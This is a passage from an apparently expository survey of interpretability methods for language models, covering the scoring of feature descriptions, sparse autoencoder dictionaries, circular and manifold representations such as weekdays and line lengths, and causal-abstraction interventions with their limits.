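These scores test whether a description predicts the feature's inputs. Some features are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. Its input description scored only 0.6 on detection, perhaps because the texts that precede such words have little in common. To score a description of effects, they generated text with and without the feature turned up and measured how much more probability the scorer assigned to the description after reading the altered text. Across features, this score had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so a pipeline that tests only inputs will reject some features that have a simple explanation.

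A description of the inputs that activate a feature can also mislead someone who wants to change the model's behaviour, because those inputs don't determine the feature's effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested how well descriptions captured both what activates a feature and how it affects the output, and found that combining input-based and output-based methods gave the best results on both tests. The output-based description was often a more abstract version of the input-based one.

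The simplest output-based method applies the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction, which brings back the vocabulary. It works for some features. Liu and Deng (2026), in *Beyond Activation Patterns*, report that a quarter of the features they studied in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 directly predict output tokens. Many others, especially in early layers, give unreadable lists. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, attribute this partly to the effects that the logit lens leaves out, in which later modules read the feature and write something new. Their method scores tokens by

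$$s = W_U \Big[\prod_{k}(I + J_k)\Big] d_i$$

where *k* runs over the later attention modules and MLPs, *I* is the identity matrix, and $J_k$ is the Jacobian of module *k*. Multiplying out the product gives one term for every route from the feature to the output. The logit lens keeps only the term *I*, the route that bypasses every module. The J-lens also includes the indirect routes, but it averages over many prompts, while Query Lens calculates the Jacobians on a particular input.

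For one feature, the logit lens returned fragments such as "anwhile" and "theless", while Query Lens returned "Everest", "summit", "GoPro" and "film", which suggest travel documentaries. A second version works back from the encoder direction to the input to find the tokens that would most increase the feature's activation. A feature can therefore fail a simple token test but pass a better one. But someone still has to turn "Everest" and "GoPro" into a statement about documentaries and then test it.

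*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates a feature's description from its decoder direction, without using texts that activate it. One feature's existing description was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the generated one was "forever". The feature's strongest activations were consistently on that word, so the shorter description fits better. The longer one probably describes what the word means, and could still score well on examples that all contain "forever".

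### An experiment with human participants

A language model used as a scorer might accept descriptions that people can't use. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people find a direction from a learned dictionary easier to understand than a single neuron, using two image-recognition networks, ResNet50 and VGG16.

They selected 80 neurons in each network. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to learn a dictionary of ten directions from its layer's activations on those images. Like a sparse autoencoder, this method approximates activations as sums of learned directions. They then chose the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images.

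In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or dictionary direction, nine contrasting images, and two new images in the middle. The participant had to pick the new image that shared a visual pattern with the first nine. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all on neurons or all on dictionary directions. Guessing would be right half the time.

Participants in the first experiment could answer correctly without noticing the pattern. For example, if all the strongly activating images show fish and all the contrasting ones show monkeys, a participant can simply choose the image without a monkey. The second experiment therefore took the contrasting images from the same or related categories where possible, and the third repeated this design on VGG16. The researchers recruited 481 people in total.

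| Experiment | Network | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| I: original design | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II: matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III: matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Participants did better with dictionary directions than with neurons each time, and on ResNet50 the gap widened once the shortcut was harder to use. The directions also influenced the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did, so they were not clearer because they were irrelevant. But Colin and colleagues judged that the category matching had only partly worked, and participants did fairly well with neurons too. Each dictionary was also learned from the images that most activated one neuron, whereas a sparse autoencoder for a language model learns from all kinds of text.

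The human evidence for language is older and concerns word embeddings. Klindt and colleagues review studies that used the word intrusion task, in which people try to spot the word that doesn't belong in a group. Making the embeddings sparse raised precision from 46% to 92% in a 2012 study and accuracy from 57% to 71% in a 2015 study. Together with the image experiments, these results are good evidence that sparse directions are easier for people to recognise. But participants did not write a description and predict activations from it, so the results support only part of the criterion.

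### High scores on networks that have learned nothing

If good descriptions show what a network has learned, they should be harder to find in a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on versions with random weights, wrote descriptions for 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance in a control that gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared.

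Features from a random network may score well because the network still gives the word "cat" a consistent starting vector, and traces of that vector survive through the layers. A feature that responds to "cat" is easy to describe, and the description predicts its activations well. Heap and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's features may be a faithful interpretation of the random network, because the network preserves some of the structure of its input. If so, the test correctly shows that the activations carry information about the text, which is true of random networks as well.

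They also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, and found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In the trained models, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random models responded to only one or a few at every depth. A feature for code errors would therefore be much stronger evidence of learning than a feature for "cat", even if both scored 0.9. The scores may still sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones, since the random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low.

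Another control keeps the trained model but replaces the learned dictionary with a random one. Paulo and colleagues applied this control to their test of effects, and features from a trained autoencoder scored clearly higher than features from a random one. In a later study of attention, learned features did no better than random directions. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) examined an attention head that carries information about whether a subject is plural. The researchers removed each of 1,024 learned features from the vector that controls where the head attends. About 11.0% of the removals cut the connection by more than half, compared with 11.6% for random directions, and the researchers stopped using that kind of dictionary. The result covers only one attention head, but it shows why a claim about a feature's use needs a random baseline.

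### Features that split or absorb one another

The features in a dictionary also depend on its size. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest, each more specific than the original. All three dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so none of them is the definitive list of Claude's concepts.

Larger dictionaries also contain rarer concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion active features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Information can still be present without a dedicated feature, because several broader features can identify something together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in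 New York state" together identify New York City. The description of one feature may therefore not explain what it contributes in combination with others.

Splitting is easy to see by comparing dictionaries, but absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one, is harder to detect. Suppose a model represents an elephant as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "animal" and one for what distinguishes elephants. Two features along these directions would each have strength 1, adding 2λ to the loss. A single feature along their sum reconstructs the same vector with a strength of about 1.41, adding only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an "elephant" feature that includes the animal part, while the "animal" feature activates on other animals but not on elephants.

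If a feature responds to mentions of animals but not elephants, the description "mentions of animals" is wrong about elephants, but a detection test might never show it. The extracts where the feature is active contain no elephants, and randomly chosen extracts where it is inactive rarely mention one. Collecting texts that fit the description and checking whether the feature responds to them can reveal the error. Templeton and colleagues say they found this harder than checking whether the texts that activate a feature fit its description, because it is hard to generate texts about a concept without bias.

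More data of the same kind doesn't always help separate features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. An intervention might separate them if they affect the output differently.

### Choosing a dictionary by the length of its descriptions

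A larger dictionary can always split features further, so researchers need a criterion for when to stop. One option is the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation is the one that lets someone reconstruct the data from the fewest bits. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies this principle to sparse autoencoders.

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet illustrate the trade-off. The smallest has exactly $2^{20}$ features, so naming one takes 20 bits in a simple code. The largest has $2^{25}$, so naming one takes 25 bits. If an activation needs 300 features from the smallest dictionary, naming them takes 6,000 bits. The largest dictionary gives a shorter description only if it needs fewer than 240 features for an equally accurate reconstruction. (This ignores the bits for the features' strengths, and a better code would give common features shorter names.)

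A complete count also includes the bits needed to describe the remaining error and the dictionary itself. If the count left out the dictionary, the best dictionary might have one entry for every activation in the data. Each activation would then need only one feature, but the dictionary would be a copy of the data and would explain nothing. Under the full count, splitting "San Francisco" into eleven features is worthwhile if the finer features save more bits than they add.

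This makes the choice of dictionary size less arbitrary and penalises both a dictionary so small that it leaves large errors and one so large that it memorises. But people may not understand the result, because the shortest code could use features that only make sense in combination. A researcher would still have to test descriptions of the individual features.

### What the features leave out

The reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% outside the dictionary. Even perfect descriptions of every feature would not explain that part. The dictionary covers much more than the strongest J-lens directions did, although the models and measures differ.

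Variance is a poor guide to importance, so researchers also replace the original activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. They divide this increase in loss by the increase from replacing the activation with zeros. If the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the reconstruction and 10 with zeros, the reconstruction does 0.2/8 = 2.5% as much damage as zeros. This percentage is small partly because zeros damage the model so badly, and a loss increase of 0.2 could still be the difference between a good language model and a much weaker one.

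In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes restricted to a few sparse features, and it gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. An ordinary probe can use the whole activation, including information the sparse autoencoder misses, so it has an advantage when the researcher already knows what to look for. *Position* (2025) therefore recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknowns. That is reasonable, but a method that loses useful information about harmful requests may also lose information about properties nobody has thought of.

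*Query Lens*, by Lee and colleagues, uses two newer collections of dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2 (2025) and Qwen-Scope (2026). Another approach is to train the language model itself to have sparse activations. In *Sparse Transformer*, the descriptions of such a model's neurons scored 0.866 on detection, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. Training a sparse model avoids the reconstruction error, but it doesn't explain an existing model.

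### Features that do not add up to the activation

A dictionary with no reconstruction error could still misdescribe a model, because the features the model uses need not add up to its activations. Suppose two perpendicular directions stand for size and furriness, and the model represents a bear as (0.8, 0.6). A later circuit that stores facts about bears reads the vector along (0.8, 0.6) and gets 1. A circuit that predicts whether something fits through a door reads the size direction and gets 0.8, and one about allergies reads the furriness direction and gets 0.6.

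All three readings are correct, and the model uses each of them. But adding the three directions in these amounts gives (1.6, 1.2), twice the actual vector. To reconstruct the vector, a sparse autoencoder can use the bear direction, the two attribute directions, or smaller amounts of all three. The sparsity penalty is lower for the bear direction, at 1λ instead of 1.4λ. With a thousand animals in the dictionary, a circuit that reads only size would then appear to depend on a thousand animal features. Using the attribute directions instead would complicate the circuits that store facts about particular animals.

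One reply is that the attributes are the real features and "bear" is only a name for a common combination of them. A model that could represent a bear only through its size and fur would arguably have no separate concept of a bear. But it would still have a circuit that responds to that combination, and a person trying to understand the circuit would want to know that it is about bears. The example is hypothetical, and it is unclear how often real models work this way. If they often do, researchers would do better to identify the circuits first and take the features from the directions those circuits read.

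The argument is an objection to using one dictionary as a complete account of a layer. It is a weaker objection to the description of a single feature, which can still predict when the "bear" feature is active and what happens when someone changes it.

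## Features that take more than one dimension

Researchers who describe sparse features one at a time assume that each direction means something by itself, but some content may depend on how vectors lie relative to one another in a plane or a larger space. A geometric criterion counts a representation as interpretable if its shape matches the structure of what it represents, such as a circle for the days of the week. To apply this criterion, a researcher collects activation vectors for many values of a known quantity, finds the few dimensions in which they differ most, and checks whether neighbouring points represent neighbouring values.

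### The week as a circle

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day *k* at an angle of 2π*k*/7 on a circle of radius 1:

$$\text{day } k \;\mapsto\; \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

With Monday at 0 degrees on a circle, each day is about 51.4 degrees further round than the last. Saturday is day 5, at 257.1 degrees. Adding two days, or 102.9 degrees, gives 360 degrees, which is the same point as 0, so two days after Saturday is Monday. On a number line, 5 + 2 = 7 is past Sunday, and the network would need another operation to get back to the start of the week. On the circle, "two days later" is the same rotation from every day, and a network can perform a rotation by multiplying by a fixed matrix.

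Neither coordinate alone gives the order of the days of the week. The first is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and the second places Monday between Thursday and Friday. No other single direction in the plane gives the order either, because the days form a cycle, and a straight line cannot preserve cyclic order.

### Ruling out two simpler features

A two-dimensional plot might show two one-dimensional features rather than one two-dimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift of its space splits it into statistically independent parts, such as a city's latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, as when a network gives each breed of dog its own dimension.

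Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the researchers measure how close a feature *f* comes to each:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

The separability index *S* is the lowest mutual information, over all rotations, between parts *a* and *b* of the rotated feature. The mixture index *M* is the largest share of the points that any narrow band contains, where *v* sets the band's direction and *c* sets its position. An irreducible feature has a high *S* and a low *M*.

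For seven equally common points spaced evenly on a circle, *S* is about 1.95 bits. It would be 0 if the parts were independent. With ε = 0.1, no band contains more than two of the seven points, so *M* is 2/7, or about 29%. For two equally common features that are never active together, *M* would be at least 50%, because one line contains every point at which the first feature is active.

Both tests are purely statistical, so passing them doesn't show that the network uses the shape.

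### Finding the circles and changing the day

To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions in sparse autoencoders by similarity and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which points vary most. In GPT-2 small, this showed circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, it showed circles for days and months. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the groups containing the three circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two indices.

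PCA isn't given the order of the days, and seven items can be ordered around a circle in 360 ways if direction doesn't matter, so the correct order is unlikely to be an accident of plotting. But it could reflect which words occur in similar contexts, whether or not the model uses the circle to calculate. GPT-2 has the circle but correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", about what guessing would achieve. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29.

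To test whether these two models use their circles, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to map the activation at the day's name onto the circle. They moved the activation to another day's point and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model's output towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

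These interventions are good evidence that the plane passes information about the day to later layers. They don't show what those layers do with that information, since a model could read the day from the circle and then calculate in some other way.

### A sum instead of a rotation

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The months form a circle at the word "August", but the model appears to find the answer by ordinary addition. In layer 18, at the end of the prompt, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. Probes could not reliably find a circle of answers at that position until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already combined the month and the number.

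The evidence comes from copying part of an activation from one prompt to another. When the researchers copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February", and this kind of copying worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly. Copying in the other direction made an addition prompt produce the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never made a month more likely. The model also distinguished 9 from 21 at this stage, although both later become September. A twelve-step circle would put them at the same point.

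Only 28 neurons in layer 18 perform most of this computation, and setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. These neurons use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. To find the day two days after Saturday, the model presumably adds 2 to a number for Saturday and then converts the sum to Monday.

This result is compatible with the earlier interventions, because the weekday circle can still supply the input to the sum. But Engels and colleagues describe the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. That claim is too strong for Llama-3.1-8B, and their experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B don't rule out a similar sum in those models.

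### The space between the days

A circle also has points between the days, which may or may not represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved Mistral's vector for a day towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next, so the circle may represent continuous time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found a small shift of the same kind in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. They then moved the vector halfway to a neighbouring day and asked the model to predict an hour, such as a train's departure time. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift outside the circle's plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

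Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" mostly moved the vector towards the centre of the circle, so the gap between two days does not represent uncertainty about which one is meant either. Gupta and colleagues also moved the vector around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Wurgaft and colleagues had reported smooth changes earlier in 2026, but they had moved the vector in a late layer, where changes pass almost directly into the token scores.

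Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model normally uses. The results on clock times don't depend on the assumption that it does, and are better evidence that Llama has seven separate states in a ring. The circle still matches the cyclic order of the days, but the researchers produced the smooth line between them by fitting a curve through seven averages.

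The days of the week are also a weak counterexample to the token-level criterion, because each name is a single token in all three models that Gupta and colleagues studied. A vocabulary readout could in principle identify the day and miss only its place in the order.

### A curve for the length of a line

The number of characters in a line is a better example, since Claude can use it to break lines while the J-lens shows no number tokens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied this ability in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve resembling a helix, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variance. A single number gives a point's position along the curve, but the curve needs several dimensions.

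A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but this does not show that the model represents the count along a single "length" direction. Height alone identifies each step of a spiral staircase, even though the staircase is not a vertical line. The curve also keeps the vectors similar in length and their neighbours far enough apart, whereas a straight line with 150 distinguishable points would need either very long vectors or very small gaps.

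Attention compares the curve with a similar one that represents the previous line's width at the newline that ended it. An attention head multiplies the vectors at two positions by learned matrices and takes the inner product of the results, which determines how much information passes between the positions. Certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The inner product is then greatest when the line is nearly full.

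A toy version with circles shows why this takes more than one dimension. Place both counts and widths at 2 degrees per character, and let the head turn the counts forward by 10 degrees. For a count *i* and a width *k*, the inner product is

$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (k - i - 5)\big)$$

The attention head's score peaks when five characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 80 characters wide. If the character count and the line width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them and rescale the result. The product would be 2,250 for a count of 45 in a line of 50 and 2,400 for a count of 30 in a line of 80, so the line with 50 characters left would score higher than the one with five.

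A single boundary head produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so Claude combines several heads with different offsets. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the likely next word.

Interventions confirmed that Claude uses the curve. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, the researchers subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the average for another count. Doing this in the six dimensions alone was enough to change whether Claude broke the line. Removing those dimensions had a large effect on Claude's predictions only where the next token was a newline.

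### Many directions or one curve

Any curve can be approximated with enough single directions. Thirty directions spaced evenly around a circle come within about 10% of every point, even with only one active at a time. The weekday circle also looks like the pentagon from the toy models of superposition, in which five separate features share a plane. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prieto and colleagues in which correlations in the training data produce cyclic arrangements of features, so calendar order does not necessarily favour a single circular feature. Neither accurate reconstruction nor a good plot can show whether the weekdays form one circular feature or several separate ones.

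Line lengths can be described either as a curve or as a set of sparse features. Gurnee and colleagues found ten sparse features that cover the curve, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. Two or three are active at a time, and together the features closely reproduce the average vectors. Dictionaries of different sizes gave very similar ranges, so the division isn't arbitrary.

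A list of these features still omits their order and the rotation that compares them with the line's width. Described feature by feature, that rotation becomes a large table of interactions between count features and width features. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax". Automatic labels can omit even more, and T-Tech's follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, reports that they often miss what such features do in counting.

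*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more precise test of how a dictionary represents a shape. A dictionary captures the shape as a whole if the same small group of directions can rebuild every point on it, and tiles the shape if different directions cover different stretches. On artificial data with known shapes, capture was best when about four features were active at once. With fewer, the shapes broke up across unrelated features, and with more, many redundant features covered the same points. Dictionaries for real language models mixed capture and tiling.

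Bhalla and colleagues also looked for shapes without using labels, by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This method recovered the known shapes in the artificial data. It can also find groups that a search for similar directions misses, which may be one reason Engels and colleagues found so few shapes they could interpret.

To apply the geometric criterion, researchers still need to know which quantity to look for. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress on line-breaking when they used only probes and interventions, partly because they had not separated the current count from the line's width. They found the curves only after using sparse features to learn which quantities Claude represents separately.

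## Interventions that match a representation to a variable

Researchers explained Claude's line breaking as a short algorithm that compares the current count with the line's width and starts a new line if the next word will not fit. Such algorithms suggest another criterion, that a representation is interpretable if it plays the role of a named variable. Changing the representation must affect the network's output in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's output. This turns Harding's use condition into an exact prediction. The variable does not need its own token, and could be the carry in an addition or the position of the correct choice in a multiple-choice question.

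### Replacing part of a run

The basic experiment is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records an activation. The researcher then runs the network on another input, the base, replaces the activation at the same place with the recorded one, and runs the remaining layers. Some researchers also use the term for replacing activations with zeros or noise. Recorded activations have the advantage that each component takes a value that some input actually produces, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) explain in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

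Patching components one at a time shows which of them matter for a task. This is slow in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. Exact patching isn't always better than these estimates. In *MIB*, it found the connections behind one task very well in GPT-2 but did much worse than the estimates in Qwen-2.5, possibly because it measures each connection separately, and the effect of replacing several together may not equal the sum of their individual effects.

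A patch that changes the answer shows that the activation matters, but not what it represents. For example, copying the whole final-layer vector always makes the model output the source's next token. To test an interpretation, the researcher has to predict the result of the patch.

### Predicting the output

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed system. The researcher writes down a high-level model, which is an algorithm with named variables, and an alignment map, which assigns each variable a part of the network's activations. The researcher then carries out the same interchange intervention on the high-level model and the network, setting a variable and its assigned activations to the values they have on the source input. The high-level model's output is the prediction for the network's output.

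Suppose a network answers questions of the form (*a* + *b*) × *c*, and a researcher hypothesizes that it computes the sum first. For the base input (3 + 5) × 2, the sum is 8 and the answer is 16. For the source input (2 + 2) × 3, the sum is 4 and the answer is 12. Replacing the base's sum with 4 while keeping its multiplier gives 4 × 2 = 8. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should also return 8 on the base input when the researcher replaces the part of its activation assigned to the sum with the corresponding part from the source run.

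The source's multiplier matters because a patch that copied the source's final answer could otherwise pass. With (2 + 2) × 2 as the source, the prediction would still be 8, and so would the source's own answer.

Mueller and colleagues take the same precaution with multiple-choice questions by changing both the position of the correct choice and the letters labelling the choices. If the base labels its choices A to D and the source's correct choice is second and labelled Q, then swapping the position should produce B, while swapping the answer letter should produce Q.

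Interchange intervention accuracy, or interchange accuracy for short, is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{\Pi \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

Here *D* is the set of pairs, and $H_{X \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on base *b* when variable *X* takes its value from source *s*. $N_{\Pi \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on *b* when the assigned part Π takes its value from *s*. The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

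How to interpret a score depends on the pairs chosen. If the correct result is "no change" for half of them, a patch that does nothing scores 50%. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that the procedure tests whether a pattern holds across the chosen pairs, which is weaker than establishing what would have happened in each individual case.

### A variable spread over many units

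The simplest alignment map assigns each variable its own set of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network in which one neuron holds ReLU($x_1 - x_2$) and another holds ReLU($x_2 - x_1$). Both neurons are zero exactly when the two inputs are equal, so the map assigns the variable "the inputs match" to the pair.

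In other networks, several variables may share the same neurons. Suppose the network for (*a* + *b*) × *c* has a two-entry activation that stores the sum along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the multiplier along (−0.8, 0.6). The base then has the activation (3.2, 7.6) and the source has (0, 5). The table shows the results of copying different parts of the source's activation into the base.

| Part copied | New activation | Sum | Multiplier | Output |
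|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | (3.2, 7.6) | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| First neuron | (0, 7.6) | 6.08 | 4.56 | 27.7 |
| Second neuron | (3.2, 5) | 5.92 | 0.44 | 2.6 |
| Both neurons | (0, 5) | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Direction (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 4.4) | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Swapping neurons doesn't produce the predicted 8, whichever neurons are chosen, even though the network computes the sum. Only a swap along the right direction changes the sum without changing the multiplier.

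Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns such directions. It applies the swap

$$h' = h_b + R R^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations and *R* is a matrix with *k* perpendicular columns of length 1. In the example *k* is 1 and the column is (0.6, 0.8). Its inner product with $h_s - h_b$ = (−3.2, −2.6) is −4, so the new activation is (3.2, 7.6) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 4.4).

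Training starts from random directions and leaves the network's weights unchanged. For each pair, DAS makes the swap, compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjusts *R* to make the predicted output more likely. Unlike a probe, which learns a direction that predicts a label, DAS learns a direction that changes the output.

In the basic method, the researcher must choose the size of the subspace, *k*, and where in the network to intervene. According to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), Boundless DAS also learns the size of the subspace, and HyperDAS trains a second network to choose where to intervene. *PLOT* (2026) matches variables to places in the network by comparing the effects of interventions on each.

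### Results on a benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of dividing an activation into parts. With DAS, they learned new directions for each variable. They also trained masks to select which neurons, or which features of existing sparse autoencoders, to swap. As a baseline, they swapped the whole vector. They included only questions the model answered correctly. The table gives interchange accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

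| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Sparse features | Whole vector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multiple choice: letter of the answer | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Multiple choice: position of the answer | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Cities: continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Cities: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Two-digit addition: carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

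DAS did best on every variable, but it was also the only method that used the algorithm's predictions to construct its directions. Sparse features did no better than neurons, which is a disappointing result for sparse autoencoders. But the test used variables the researchers had already named, so it provides little evidence about discovering unknown ones.

The perfect scores for the answer's letter are weak evidence for an isolated variable, since copying the whole vector at the best layer also scored 100%. The results for the answer's position are more convincing. DAS scored 91%, compared with 68% for copying the whole vector, so the learned directions separated the position from other information in the same activation.

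None of the methods clearly found the carry. Results for Gemma-2 2B were at chance, and Mueller and colleagues describe the Llama results as only faint signs of success. The models may not compute a carry at all, or they may store it in a form that linear directions can't isolate. The first explanation is plausible for Llama, because Feucht and colleagues found neurons in it that represent sums with several circles of different periods, which need not involve carrying a one.

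### Side effects on other variables

A researcher can change one variable in an algorithm and leave the others alone. The questions about cities test whether the same is true of a model's representation. If a researcher swaps the part of the representation assigned to a city's country, the model should change its answer about the country but not about the language. Half of the prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another one, so a method can't score well by changing everything.

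Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested the same kind of independence with sparse features in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or fantasy). The features looked well separated when judged by correlation, and most were sensitive to only one concept. But each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten features to reach its full accuracy.

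The researchers then picked the feature that best matched each value, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest normal activation. A probe on the final layer measured the change in every concept. They defined a feature's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in the log-odds of value *j* when they steer the feature for value *i*, and the sum runs over the values of the other concepts.

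Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the training data. In every case, the combined side effects were larger than the intended effect. The scores are low partly because the side effects are summed over at least seven other values. At a selectivity of 0.5, the typical side effect on one value is about a quarter of the intended effect, which is still too large for a feature that is supposed to act as a single variable.

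To test whether the side effects came from interference between features, Mueller, Lee and colleagues steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The combined effect matched the sum almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98. The features therefore hardly interacted, yet each one still affected several concepts. Showing that two features occupy separate directions is not enough to show that they control separate variables.

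Setting a feature to five times its maximum may push the network into states it never normally reaches, so an ordinary swap could have smaller side effects. The study also covers only four concepts in artificial sentences. It still shows that a feature can look like a clean variable in correlations but not behave like one when someone changes it.

### When any network can match any algorithm

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes high interchange accuracy to mean that a network faithfully implements the hypothesised algorithm. Whether this inference holds depends on the alignment map. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components were substantially better at locating the variables in *MIB*. This could be because models store some variables non-linearly, or because the map itself is doing the computation.

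Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the definition of causal abstraction does nothing to prevent this. An alignment map only has to be reversible, so that the researcher can convert an activation into variables, swap one, and convert the result back. If there is no other limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network with perfect accuracy under five conditions:

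1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to line up with the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

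The theorem covers swaps that use values from real runs, which is the kind researchers use. Its conditions are fairly mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, ignoring numerical rounding, the second condition holds almost surely for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every token.

For example, suppose a network has memorised the answers to every question of the form (*a* + *b*) × *c* and never computes a sum. Because each question has its own activation, an unrestricted map can compute the sum from the activation and put it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the coordinates might contain a sum of 4 and a multiplier of 2. The third condition guarantees that the network returns 8 for some activation, and the map can convert the swapped coordinates into that activation. Every swap therefore succeeds,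 even though the map, rather than the network, does the arithmetic.

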